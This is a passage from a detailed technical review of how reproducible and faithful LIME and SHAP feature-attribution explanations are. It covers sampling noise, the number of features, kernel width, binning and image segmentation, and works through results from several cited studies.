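Real effects can easily be smaller than that. If all 600 columns contributed equally and independently to the output, each would have a correlation with it of only $1/\sqrt{600}$, or 0.04. A real recurrent network probably relies much more on some columns than on others, so the strongest may stand out. But below the first few places, LIME will often choose between weak real effects and irrelevant columns that correlate with the output by chance, and those irrelevant columns change with each new set of samples. Raising the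 number of samples to 5,000 would lower the largest chance correlation to about 0.05, which is still above 0.04.

Some of the disagreement between runs may be less serious than the Jaccard index suggests. A patient's temperature usually changes little from one hour to the next, and Zhou and colleagues filled in missing values with the most recent reading, so neighbouring columns often hold the same number. If one run selects temperature at hour 23 and another at hour 24, these count as a complete mismatch in the index, but a doctor would interpret them in much the same way. Adding up each measurement's scores across the 24 hours before comparing runs would show how much of the instability comes from runs selecting different hours of the same measurement.

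### What flattening does to time

The network still receives its inputs in the right order, because LIME reshapes each sample back into 24 hours before querying it, but the surrogate does not use that order. Shuffling the 600 columns before fitting the linear model would give the same coefficients in a different arrangement. With only five features, the surrogate also cannot easily represent a pattern such as six hours of rising temperature, even if the network responds to it.

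Flattening also makes the samples less realistic than they were for the breast masses. Because LIME draws each hour's column separately, a sampled patient's temperature can jump from very high to very low and back within three hours. Age and sex each appear 24 times, once per hour, so they can also change from hour to hour.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may be unsuitable for approximating a recurrent network on data collected over time, and they call the use of perturbation methods on such data an open problem. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) make the same criticism of LIME and SHAP for models that predict how a business or hospital process will end. Their alternative compares the real sequence of events only with sequences that the process could produce. On 22 datasets, it generally gave more stable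 and more concise explanations than LIME and SHAP.

The sepsis results do not show whether the recurrent network or the number of features causes most of the instability, because the sepsis experiment used a different type of model, different data and 20 times as many features as the breast cancer experiments. Separating the causes would require, for example, training a random forest on the same 600 columns, or a recurrent network on far fewer of them.

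### Measurements from 2026

Recent experiments that use the same type of model throughout give some idea of how the number of features affects LIME's explanations. In *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks*, Alqahtani, Alakeel and Abuhaimed (2026) trained an ensemble of decision-tree models on each of three datasets to recognize attacks on internet-connected devices. They ran LIME ten times on each of 200 test cases per dataset. In a deletion test, they also replaced LIME's top features with their median values and compared the fall in predicted probability with the fall after replacing random features.

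| Dataset | Features | Jaccard index, top seven | R² of the surrogate | Fall after replacing top features | Fall after replacing random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIoT2023 | 46 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 59 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| TON_IoT | 124 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.07 |

An index of 0.53 corresponds to about five shared features out of seven, and 0.21 to about two and a half. Reproducibility fell as the number of features rose, which fits the argument about chance correlations. This evidence is at best suggestive, because there are only three datasets and they also differ in their attacks and number of classes.

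The linear surrogate's poor fit is another likely cause. Its R² values show that it reproduced only about a fifth of the variation in the ensemble's output, which makes the coefficients noisier. Alqahtani and colleagues describe the explanations' fidelity as consistently high because, in their deletion test, replacing the top features had about five to seven times the effect of replacing random ones. That result supports their description, but the low R² values do not.

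The results of the deletion test and the Jaccard index are compatible. Network traffic features such as packet counts, byte counts and durations tend to rise together, so an ensemble may use many of them at once. Each run can then select seven features that matter while leaving out others that matter just as much. An analyst can reasonably treat a listed feature as relevant, but should not conclude that a missing one is irrelevant. Alqahtani and colleagues also advise against treating a single LIME output as the explanation of a prediction.

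LIME is much more reproducible under easier conditions. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest of 200 trees on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The model had only 12 features as LIME counts them. Patel ran LIME five times on the prediction for each of 120 people, with 5,000 samples and LIME's binning switched off. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, and the median overlap between their top three features was 100%.

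With 12 features, a correlation of 0.944 would result from swapping two pairs of features, each pair two places apart in the ranking. Since the top three usually stayed the same, most of the movement must have been further down the list. The surrogate's median R² was 0.545, far higher than in the intrusion detection study. Patel's experiment therefore had at least two advantages over that study, fewer features and a better linear fit, and we cannot tell from it which mattered more.

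Patel tested whether replacing each person's exact age with a representative age for their age band would change LIME's score for age. In four of the six versions of this test, the typical change was no larger than the change from rerunning LIME on the original data. Even here, someone who compared one explanation from before the replacement with one from after could easily have attributed to the age bands a difference that came from LIME's random sampling.

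El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, ran LIME repeatedly on a neural network, a random forest and a boosted-tree model for each of four intrusion detection datasets. LIME gave identical top features in every run (a Jaccard index of 1.0) for all three models on two of the datasets, but for none of the models on the other two.

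They then changed how LIME draws its samples so that every sample obeyed a set of rules about network traffic. For instance, a connection that does not use TCP could no longer have TCP flags, and a maximum could no longer be smaller than the corresponding average. With these samples, the index in the same six combinations fell to between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575.

The models may have reacted so strongly and consistently to impossible traffic that a few coefficients became too large for chance to reorder. Perfect repetition would then be a result of bad samples. The experiment does not establish this, because the new version changed the sampling distribution and enforced the rules at the same time. The standard runs would also give identical results if they shared a seed, which is worth ruling out first.

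The realistic samples also did not clearly make the explanations more faithful. El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced features with their average values and measured whether those with higher scores had more effect on the output. For the neural networks, the mean correlation between score and effect was 0.28 with ordinary LIME and −0.07 with the version that used realistic samples. But replacing one value with an average can itself break the traffic rules, so this test may favour ordinary LIME, which learned from samples that also broke them.

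## LIME and SHAP on six kinds of classifier

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, tested LIME and SHAP on six kinds of classifier on each of four datasets. Because the classifiers learned from the same data, comparing them can show whether an explanation method suits some kinds of model better than others. For every classifier, they took 100 cases and explained each prediction 50 times with LIME and 50 times with SHAP. LIME drew its default 5,000 samples per explanation.

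Two of the classifiers, a linear classifier and a logistic regression, add up weighted features. The other four are a random forest of 50 shallow trees, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which uses the three most similar training cases), a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and a support vector machine with a distance-based kernel. The table shows the proportion of unseen cases that each classifier got right.

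| Classifier | Drug consumption (10 features) | Heart risk (15 features) | Breast cancer (30 features) | Arrhythmia (279 features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.925 | 0.892 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Neural network | 0.904 | 0.865 | 0.979 | 0.765 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.828 | 0.832 | 0.986 | 0.684 |
| Random forest | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.934 | 0.838 |
| Logistic | 0.588 | 0.670 | 0.986 | 0.746 |
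| Linear | 0.583 | 0.665 | 0.969 | 0.635 |

### Four measures of an explanation

Each explanation shows the user its top $K$ features, usually four or eight. Amparore and colleagues score each explanation on four measures that range from 0 to 1.

Reiteration similarity measures reproducibility as the average Jaccard index over all pairs of the 50 explanations of one prediction, so it depends on which features appear but not on their order.

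Local concordance compares the surrogate $g$ with the model $f$ at the explained input itself:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-|f(x)-g(x)|\bigr)$$

LIME's surrogate can use only the $K$ features shown. SHAP's scores plus a baseline equal the model's output when the user keeps every score, so leaving features out usually lowers SHAP's concordance.

Local fidelity makes a similar comparison on random samples around the input. It is an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) that treats the model's labels as correct and the surrogate's labels as predictions. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that this measure could favour LIME, which fits its surrogate to samples of the same kind.

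Prescriptivity measures whether the explanation works as a recipe for changing the decision. It takes the nearest point $x'$ at which the surrogate's output is ½, the boundary between the two classes, and checks whether the model's own output there is also close to ½:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-2\,|f(x')-\tfrac12|\bigr)$$

In the paper's example, a neural network predicts a heart risk of 0.81 for a fictional patient. Changing three features as the SHAP explanation suggests, including a cut in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, lowers the output to 0.49, which is a prescriptivity of 0.98. Amparore and colleagues picked this case because it scored well, and they warn that the changes would alter the prediction but might not affect the patient's health. Their printed formula for $x'$ also appears to be wrong, because it moves each feature far enough to reach the boundary on its own, so moving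 several together would overshoot.

The measures can rank explanations differently. For one person in the drug data, the random forest gave a probability of 0.72 of frequent caffeine use. With four features, LIME's surrogate had an average concordance of 0.78, so it typically missed the forest's output by about 0.22. An underestimate of that size would give a probability of 0.50, which is the decision boundary. SHAP's four features had a higher concordance, 0.949, and were the same in all 50 runs, but SHAP's local fidelity was only 0.375, compared with 0.762 for LIME.

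The two methods define importance differently. LIME measures how the output changes as a feature varies around the input, while SHAP measures how it changes when the feature moves from a background value, such as the dataset's average, to its actual value. A surrogate built from SHAP scores can therefore match the model at the input but follow it badly in the surrounding region.

### Why SHAP repeated exactly with ten features

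SHAP's scores are Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when the feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(F-|S|-1)!}{F!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

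$F$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their real values and the rest have background values. Suppose a model outputs 0.3 with neither of two features, 0.5 with only A, 0.4 with only B and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the output by 0.2 if A is added first and by 0.5 if it is added after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. B's Shapley value is 0.25, and the two values sum to the full rise of 0.6.

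A set of $F$ features has $2^F$ subsets, which can be too many to evaluate. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version that Amparore and colleagues tested, evaluates at most $2F+2{,}048$ of them by default. That is enough to cover every subset of up to 11 features, which have 2,048. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, almost twice the limit, and the 30 breast cancer measurements have over a billion, of which Kernel SHAP evaluates at most 2,108.

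With more than eleven features, Kernel SHAP has to sample subsets, and its scores depend on which subsets it draws. This is why its explanations repeated perfectly on the drug data but became unstable on the other three datasets. SHAP's reiteration similarity was slightly higher than LIME's on average, but both methods had cases where it was very low. Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not generally more stable than LIME, and that its advantage helps in practice only when there are few features.

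Later evidence favors SHAP somewhat more. Conti and colleagues ran both methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs, changing only the seed, for four kinds of model and four datasets. They counted how many of the top features had score distributions that barely overlapped, since features with overlapping scores can swap places between runs. On two of the datasets, SHAP hardly varied and always did at least as well as LIME. SHAP usually did better overall, but on heart disease data, where it did vary, LIME did strictly better for 26% of inputs with a random forest and 20% with a support vector machine.

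Having few features also doesn't guarantee that SHAP's explanations will repeat. Hwang and colleagues used Kernel SHAP on datasets with eight or ten features and evaluated every subset of features. The explanations still changed between runs, because each run drew a new set of 100 background rows from the training data. SHAP's perfect repeatability on the drug data must therefore have depended on a fixed background as well. Replacing the random rows with cluster averages made the explanations more repeatable, but they could then differ sharply from explanations based on the full training data.

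### Which classifiers were hard to explain

On the drug data, LIME was highly reproducible only for the linear and logistic classifiers, and more so when it showed more features. Larger sets of features overlap more by chance, which explains some of this increase. Two random sets of four features out of ten have an average Jaccard index of 0.27, while two random sets of eight average 0.67 because they must share at least six features.

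Across all four datasets, the neural network and the support vector machine were the hardest to explain reproducibly. Amparore and colleagues found this a little surprising, because the promoters of these methods had recommended them especially for neural networks.

The choice of $K$ can exaggerate such differences if the cut-off falls between two features with nearly equal scores. When Conti and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions of customer churn, the top six features stood clearly apart from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but the top four for only about 30%. Comparing lists of four would therefore make LIME look less reliable on this forest than comparing lists of six.

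The other measures are stronger evidence that linear explanations did not suit these classifiers. On the drug data, both LIME and SHAP explanations of the neural network and the support vector machine had very low local fidelity. They were also of little use for working out how to change a decision, however many features they included. LIME's surrogates often failed to match the output of these two classifiers, and of the nearest-neighbour classifier, even at the input being explained.

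The six classifiers rank in the same order of accuracy on the drug and heart risk data, with the linear classifier lowest and the support vector machine highest. On the drug data, the support vector machine classified 93% of cases correctly and the linear classifier only 58%, so a single straight-line rule could not express most of what the support vector machine had learned. A linear fit might still work very close to one person, but LIME fits its line to samples spread about as widely as the training data.

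### Wider and deeper networks

Amparore and colleagues also varied the neural network, using 500 cases from the heart risk data and explanations of four features. In one series they widened a single hidden layer, and in the other they added hidden layers of five units each. Reproducibility tended to fall as the networks became more non-linear, but the decline was irregular, and some simpler networks also had unstable explanations. Reproducibility differed little between cases the network classified correctly and those it misclassified.

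Widening the layer raised accuracy from 0.677 to 0.865, while adding layers raised it only from 0.687 to 0.720. The linear classifier scored 0.665 on the same data, so the narrowest network had hardly learned more than a linear rule. Widening therefore changed how much the network had learned as well as its size, and we can't tell which made the explanations less reproducible. If each result comes from a single trained network, the training seed could also account for some of the irregularity.

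### Unstable explanations or a badly fitted model?

The accuracy table suggests another explanation for the support vector machine's results on two of the four datasets, so the results may not mean that LIME and SHAP are inherently unsuited to both neural networks and support vector machines.

The support vector machine scored 0.629 on the breast cancer data, about what a model would score by calling every mass benign, since about 63% of them are. The other classifiers all scored at least 0.934. On arrhythmia, the support vector machine scored 0.500, again the lowest of the six. A model that always gave the same answer would get that score if half the test patients belonged to each class, but Amparore and colleagues do not give the class shares.

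If the support vector machine's output was nearly constant, the true coefficients were all close to zero and LIME was ranking sampling noise. The instability would then reflect a badly fitted model more than a property of support vector machines in general. The accuracies suggest this explanation, but the paper did not test it.

The support vector machine computes the similarity of two cases as $\exp(-2d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random masses averages 60, or 2 for each of the 30 features, which gives a similarity of $e^{-120}$, or about $10^{-52}$. It is therefore plausible that each training case affects the output only for cases very close to it, and that the model returns a constant everywhere else.

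On the drug and heart risk data, by contrast, the support vector machine was the most accurate of the six classifiers, so it was not giving everyone the same label. But LIME may have had the same problem there. With ten features on the same scale, the typical similarity is still only $e^{-40}$. The nearest training case can have just enough influence to make the label correct while the output stays almost flat across LIME's samples. If that happened here, the narrow kernel is the cause, and a support vector machine with a wider kernel might be much easier to explain.

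Bad fitting probably doesn't explain all of these results, though. In the breast cancer runs with 1,000 samples, LIME could reproduce only the first feature for a support vector machine that classified over 90% of masses correctly. Bad fitting also doesn't explain the results for the neural network, which was among the more accurate classifiers on most of these datasets. The support vector machine could be checked directly by measuring how much its output varies over LIME's samples. If it barely varies, low reiteration similarity is not evidence that LIME is unsuited to this type of model.

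### Boosted trees and neural networks

Yaacov and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that the type of model matters. They compared LIME and Kernel SHAP with their own method for explaining predictions about business and hospital processes. They trained XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree model, and a neural network on each of 22 datasets. They then explained ten cases per dataset with ten different seeds, changing nothing else, and scored how similar the explanations were from 0 to 1.

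LIME was more reproducible on XGBoost than on the neural network in 21 of the 22 datasets. Its average score was 0.87 on XGBoost and 0.67 on the neural network, and in the most extreme case the scores were 0.85 and 0.28. Poor fitting of the neural network cannot explain this, because it was at least as accurate as XGBoost on 18 of the datasets.

Yaacov and colleagues suggest that SHAP is less sensitive than LIME to the type of classifier, but their results give only limited support for this. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets. On the other ten, it was also more reproducible on XGBoost in nine cases and tied in one. On the three of these ten datasets with more than 300 kinds of event, SHAP scored 0.23, 0.28 and 0.34 on the neural network, compared with 0.77, 0.97 and 0.80 on XGBoost.

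One possible reason is that a boosted-tree model ignores any input it never uses for a split, whereas a neural network usually gives every input at least a little weight. With hundreds of inputs, the important ones would then stand out more clearly in the tree model. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it included only one design of each model.

The result does not hold for every neural network. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) applied LIME to a network with four hidden layers on eight standard datasets, including the breast cancer data. Linear surrogates gave explanations that were highly stable over repeated runs but that the paper calls overly simplistic. More flexible surrogates approximated the network better, but their explanations could vary more from run to run. Choosing a surrogate by reproducibility alone would therefore have favoured the linear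 one, which fit the network less well.

### Small changes of input

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, tested robustness by changing the input instead of the seed. They added 3% random noise to the numerical features of business records and measured how far the SHAP values moved. All four of their models were tree ensembles, for which a specialised version of SHAP computes Shapley values exactly, so the seed does not affect the explanations. A score of 0.95 means the noise changed an explanation by about 5% of its size, with the top features weighted most heavily.

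| Data and training | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn, original | 0.954 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Customer churn, balanced | 0.955 | 0.858 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| German credit, original | 0.973 | 0.894 | 0.930 | 0.969 |
| German credit, balanced | 0.959 | 0.910 | 0.905 | 0.956 |
| Staff leaving, original | 0.936 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.961 |
| Staff leaving, balanced | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.700 | 0.867 |

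For the "balanced" rows, Văduva and colleagues added synthetic examples of the rarer class before training. They describe the random forest as the most stable model throughout, but in their table CatBoost is more stable on both versions of the staff data.

The training data could matter more than the type of model. On the original staff data, LightGBM tied for second place in robustness with 0.936, but after balancing it came last with 0.700. The random forest also fell, from 0.936 to 0.772, though the earlier model had identified few of the employees who left. It was right 83.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everybody stays, which would have been right 83.9% of the time because only 16.1% left. Balancing made the forest better at finding leavers but made its explanations less robust.

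A low score here does not necessarily count against SHAP. SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so they have to change if the noise changes the prediction. Averaging many separate trees probably makes a forest's output smoother than that of most boosted models, so noise would change its predictions and SHAP values less.

Robustness also differs between models of the same type. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, slightly changed the inputs of two neural networks and recomputed their SHAP scores. They report that the explanations were stable for a network that detects faults in power systems, but less so for one that predicts the energy use of buildings. The networks have six and seven inputs, few enough for Kernel SHAP to evaluate every subset, so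 the difference need not come from sampling subsets. This is weak evidence, because they tested only one network per task and the tasks were of different kinds.

### Comparing explanations across models

In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) trained five classifiers on records of 615 patients and compared how SHAP ranked the features for each. The rankings were very similar among the three tree ensembles, with rank correlations between 0.923 and 0.958.

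This agreement shows that the three models relied on similar blood markers, at least according to SHAP. It does not show that tree ensembles are easier to explain than the other two models, a logistic regression and a support vector machine. Alalawi used exact SHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the others. The data have 12 features, just too many for Kernel SHAP to cover every subset under its default limit. A difference between a tree ensemble and the support vector machine could so come from the models or from the two versions of SHAP. Running Kernel SHAP on the tree ensembles too would separate these two causes.

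## What changes when the settings change and the seed does not

Fixing the seed makes LIME's explanations repeatable, but it does not determine which settings to use. Two analysts can use the same seed, choose different but equally defensible kernel widths, and get different explanations of the same prediction.

In his online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar illustrates this by explaining a model's prediction at x = 1.6 with three kernel widths. The example uses a single feature, which appears to have a negative effect, a positive effect or none, depending on the width. SLDS LMU's chapter gives numbers for a similar case, a random forest trained on a wave-shaped relationship. At one point on the curve, a kernel width of 0.08 gives a slope of −4.5, which fits the nearby curve well, while a width of 2 gives a slope of +0.64. Sampling noise cannot explain the change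 of sign, because the +0.64 is an average over many runs.

A kernel can be too narrow as well as too wide. In a simulation in the same chapter, a feature had a slope of 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the right slope on each side. Wider kernels returned an average of the two slopes, and narrower ones gave slopes that varied widely between runs. For a model that was linear everywhere, any width worked unless it was very small. The chapter suggests using the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients, and some later variants of LIME choose the width automatically.

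### What LIME would return with unlimited samples

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. Their analysis covers the default version for tables, apart from feature selection and the small ridge penalty. Their formula simplifies to a difference between two averages of the model's output $f$:

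$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f\mid j\text{ in the same bin}]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f\mid j\text{ in another bin}]$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$, "the same bin" means the bin of the explained input, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the kernel-weighted average over LIME's samples. This limit depends on the kernel width and the choice of bins, but not on the seed. With 30 features, the proof guarantees convergence only for more than $10^{19}$ samples. In practice, 5,000 seem to be enough at ordinary widths, since experiments with that number agree well with the theory.

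For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the feature's slope multiplied by a factor, which is the feature's average value inside the bin minus its average value outside it. Each coefficient is therefore proportional to the model's gradient for that feature, and a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero.

But the factor varies between features. For a normally distributed feature with a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.69 if the explained value is in the top quartile, but only 0.43 if the value is in the quartile just above the mean. One feature can therefore get a score about four times that of another with the same slope. With the same model, switching from four bins to ten reduces the factor for a value just above the mean from 0.43 to 0.14.

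Under the default settings, the kernel width has no effect on these limits for a linear model. The default kernel depends only on how many features are in a different bin, so it gives equal weight to all of a feature's other bins. The width does affect the limits when one feature's effect depends on another's value.

### How a kernel width can hide an important feature

With a different kernel, even a linear model can cause trouble. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, kept the bins but weighted each sample by its actual distance from the input. They explained the model

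$$f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$$

using ten features, eight of which the model ignored. With a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, and close to zero for the rest. When they reduced the width to 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ disappeared, although the model relies on $x_2$ exactly as much as on $x_1$.

For example, suppose a model has a single feature with a slope of 10, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the explained value is 0.5. This value falls in the quartile from 0 to 0.67. With a very wide kernel, the coefficient is 4.3, because values inside the quartile are higher on average than values outside it. As the kernel narrows, the outside values nearest to 0.5, which lie just above 0.67, count for more. At a width of 0.69, the averages inside and outside the quartile are equal, so the coefficient is zero. At a width of 0.5, the coefficient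 is −1.1, which has the opposite sign to the slope.

The width $\nu$ at which the coefficient vanishes satisfies

$$\nu^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{\xi-m}{m-\mu}$$

where $\xi$ is the explained value, $m$ is the midpoint of its bin, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the samples. Such a width exists only if the explained value is on the same side of the mean as the midpoint and farther out.

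The LIME package's default kernel cannot hide a linear model's features in this way. But *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that, for other models, coefficients can also cancel at certain widths of that kernel.

### A model that switches rules

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested LIME on a model that switches between two rules. If the sixth feature is negative, the output is twice the second feature. If it is positive, the output is five times the fourth feature. For inputs with a negative sixth feature, LIME still gave the fourth feature a non-zero score, although the model does not use it there. (The feature labels in the paper's plot match its formula only if they count from zero, so this is the most likely reading.)

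Amoukou and Brunel showed this by experiment but had not yet proved a general result for LIME. The formula for unlimited samples explains what they found. With a wide kernel, about half of the weight falls on samples whose sixth feature is positive, whatever its sign in the input being explained. If the second and fourth features have the same distribution and both are in the top quartile, LIME gives the unused one 2.5 times the score of the one that matters.

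A step function makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a model scores breast masses using three measurements:

- If the radius is in the bottom quartile, the output is 0.2 when texture is in the top quartile, and 0 otherwise.
- For any larger radius, the output is 0.6 when smoothness is in the top quartile, and 0 otherwise.

The mass being explained has a radius in the bottom quartile and texture and smoothness in the top quartile, so the model outputs 0.2. Lowering the texture would reduce the output to 0, but lowering the smoothness would not change it.

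Let $q$ be the share of the total weight on samples with a bottom-quartile radius. Texture matters only in those samples, so its coefficient is $0.2q$. Smoothness matters only in the others, so its coefficient is $0.6(1-q)$. The coefficient for radius is $-0.4q$. The kernel width determines $q$, which is 31% at the default width for three features, 64% at a width of 0.55 and 88% at 0.40.

| Measurement | True effect for this mass | LIME, width 1.30 (default) | LIME, width 0.55 | LIME, width 0.40 |
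|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Smoothness | 0 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Radius | −0.40 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.35 |

At the default width, the irrelevant measurement gets by far the highest score even with unlimited samples, and an explanation limited to two features would leave out texture.

Narrowing the kernel works here because the model has only three features. With 30 features, changing the kernel width alone cannot make LIME both local and usable. Reducing the width from the default 4.1 to 1 would hardly make the altered rows more local, since a given feature would still match in only 35% of them by weight. Yet the one unaltered row would already outweigh the other 4,999 combined by about seven to one, leaving them so little weight that the ridge penalty would largely determine the coefficients.

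Amoukou and Brunel also tested the kernel width on real data. They trained a random forest on 80% of a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, then explained its predictions for the rest. Halving the kernel width from the median distance between applicants reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. Some of these reversals may be noise, because a coefficient close to zero can change sign whenever LIME draws new samples. Rerunning LIME at the same width would have shown how many signs change from sampling alone.

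### Exact ages and age bands

Patel's test of age bands on census data includes that control. The test used three, five or ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people in each. The random forest stayed the same throughout and received the midpoint of each person's band as their age. With three bands of equal width, it received an age of 29.2 for everyone younger than 41.3.

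Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people with LIME and Kernel SHAP, using exact ages and then each set of bands. Each ratio in the table is the typical change in the score for age when bands replace exact ages, divided by the typical change when ages stay exact and only the seed changes. A ratio above 1 means the bands changed the score more than a new seed would.

| Ages given to the forest | Kernel SHAP, ratio | LIME, ratio | LIME, median R² |
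|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | – | 0.545 |
| 3 equal ranges | 59.4 | 3.2 | 0.544 |
| 5 equal ranges | 9.1 | 0.59 | 0.543 |
| 10 equal ranges | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.544 |
| 3 equal groups | 17.0 | 1.15 | 0.544 |
| 5 equal groups | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.544 |
| 10 equal groups | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.545 |

The bands changed SHAP's score for age by more than seed variation did in all six versions. Patel used the same random samples before and after introducing the bands, so even a small difference came from the bands. LIME's ratios below 1 therefore do not mean that the bands had no effect on LIME.

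SHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault. Patel proved that, for Kernel SHAP, adding the bands is equivalent to explaining the original forest with the person's age and the ages in the background data rounded to bands, so the forest does receive a different input. SHAP scores also have to change whenever the prediction does, while LIME's intercept can absorb such a shift. Predictions changed little overall, with at most seven of the 120 people (5.8%) moving to the other income class.

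With age split into three equal ranges, LIME's typical score for age changed by more than three times the seed variation, but the median R² of its local fit only fell from 0.545 to 0.544. We should expect this, because LIME fits a new surrogate to the forest using the banded ages, and R² measures how well that surrogate fits without comparing it to the earlier one.

Turning on LIME's default binning raised the median R² to about 0.62, but it also made the coefficient for age a comparison between quartiles instead of a slope. The higher R² does not mean that this comparison describes age's effect more accurately. Patel studied one feature, one dataset and one model, so the ratios may not hold in other cases.

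### Dividing a document into regions

For images, users also have to choose how to divide the picture into regions. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found in *What does LIME really see in images?* that for smooth models, a region's coefficient is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. Integrated gradients are attributions that add up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline image to the image being explained. Moving a boundary changes which pixels go into the sum, so the coefficients can change even with unlimited samples.

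*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* measured the practical effect on scanned documents. The study trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to sort documents into 16 categories, then explained the network's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. Each explanation used up to 8,000 samples and hid regions by turning them black.

The study compared nine ways of dividing a page. Two, Quickshift and SLIC, are standard algorithms that group neighbouring pixels by colour and position. The other seven used rectangular grids, boxes around the text found by text-recognition software, or both. The researchers ran the deletion test and an insertion test, which starts with every region hidden and restores the highest-scored regions first. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

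| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, background as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, background in 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
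| Text boxes, background in 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, background in 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes, background in 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The last five rows give the clearest comparison, because the text boxes stay the same and only the background grid becomes finer. Each refinement made the explanations less reproducible. When a grid cell is cut into ten pieces, each piece usually has a smaller effect on the output, but the random error in its coefficient does not shrink as much, so the ranking of the pieces is more likely to change by chance.

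Local fit sometimes improved as reproducibility got worse. Between the 10 × 10 and 30 × 10 grids, R² rose from 0.244 to 0.285 while the rank correlation fell from 0.763 to 0.615. Quickshift also had a much higher R² than SLIC, but its explanations were far less reproducible.

The version with the highest R², 0.571, had the worst deletion score. The text-box version, which left the background out of the regions, had almost the same R², 0.557, and the best insertion and deletion scores in the study. The two versions are not perfectly comparable, because the text-box version apparently never hides the background, so its tests start and end with different images. The deletion scores also need a comparison with regions removed in random order. Quickshift's low score of 0.073 may not show that it found the important regions, because the network's confidence might collapse whenever black patches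 cover enough of a page, whichever regions they hide.

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME could expose a flaw in the network. Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier research found that networks often rely on them. Of 60 documents checked, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC regions, LIME ranked the code in the top five for only five of those 15 documents, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC can merge a small code with the paper around it or split it between several regions, and either can hide the code's effect.

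This is suggestive evidence for using text boxes, but the researchers chose the 15 documents because the text-box version had ranked the code first. They do not report how often SLIC ranked a code highly when the text boxes did not. A more direct test of which explanations were right would be to cover only the code in each of the 60 documents and measure the change in the network's output.

### What a good fit score can detect

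A low R² is a useful warning that a weighted sum of the chosen features cannot reproduce the model's behaviour on LIME's samples. With LIME's default settings for tables, most of those samples are not near the explained input, so Molnar overstates when he writes that fidelity gives a good idea of how reliable the surrogate is near that input.

The three-measurement model for breast masses shows how misleading R² can be. At the default width, R² is 0.69, higher than the median in Patel's experiment, although the measurement LIME scores highest has no effect on this mass's prediction. Narrowing the kernel to 0.55 brings all three coefficients closer to their true values but lowers R² to 0.58, so anyone choosing between these two widths by R² would pick the worse explanation. At 0.40, R² rises to 0.80.

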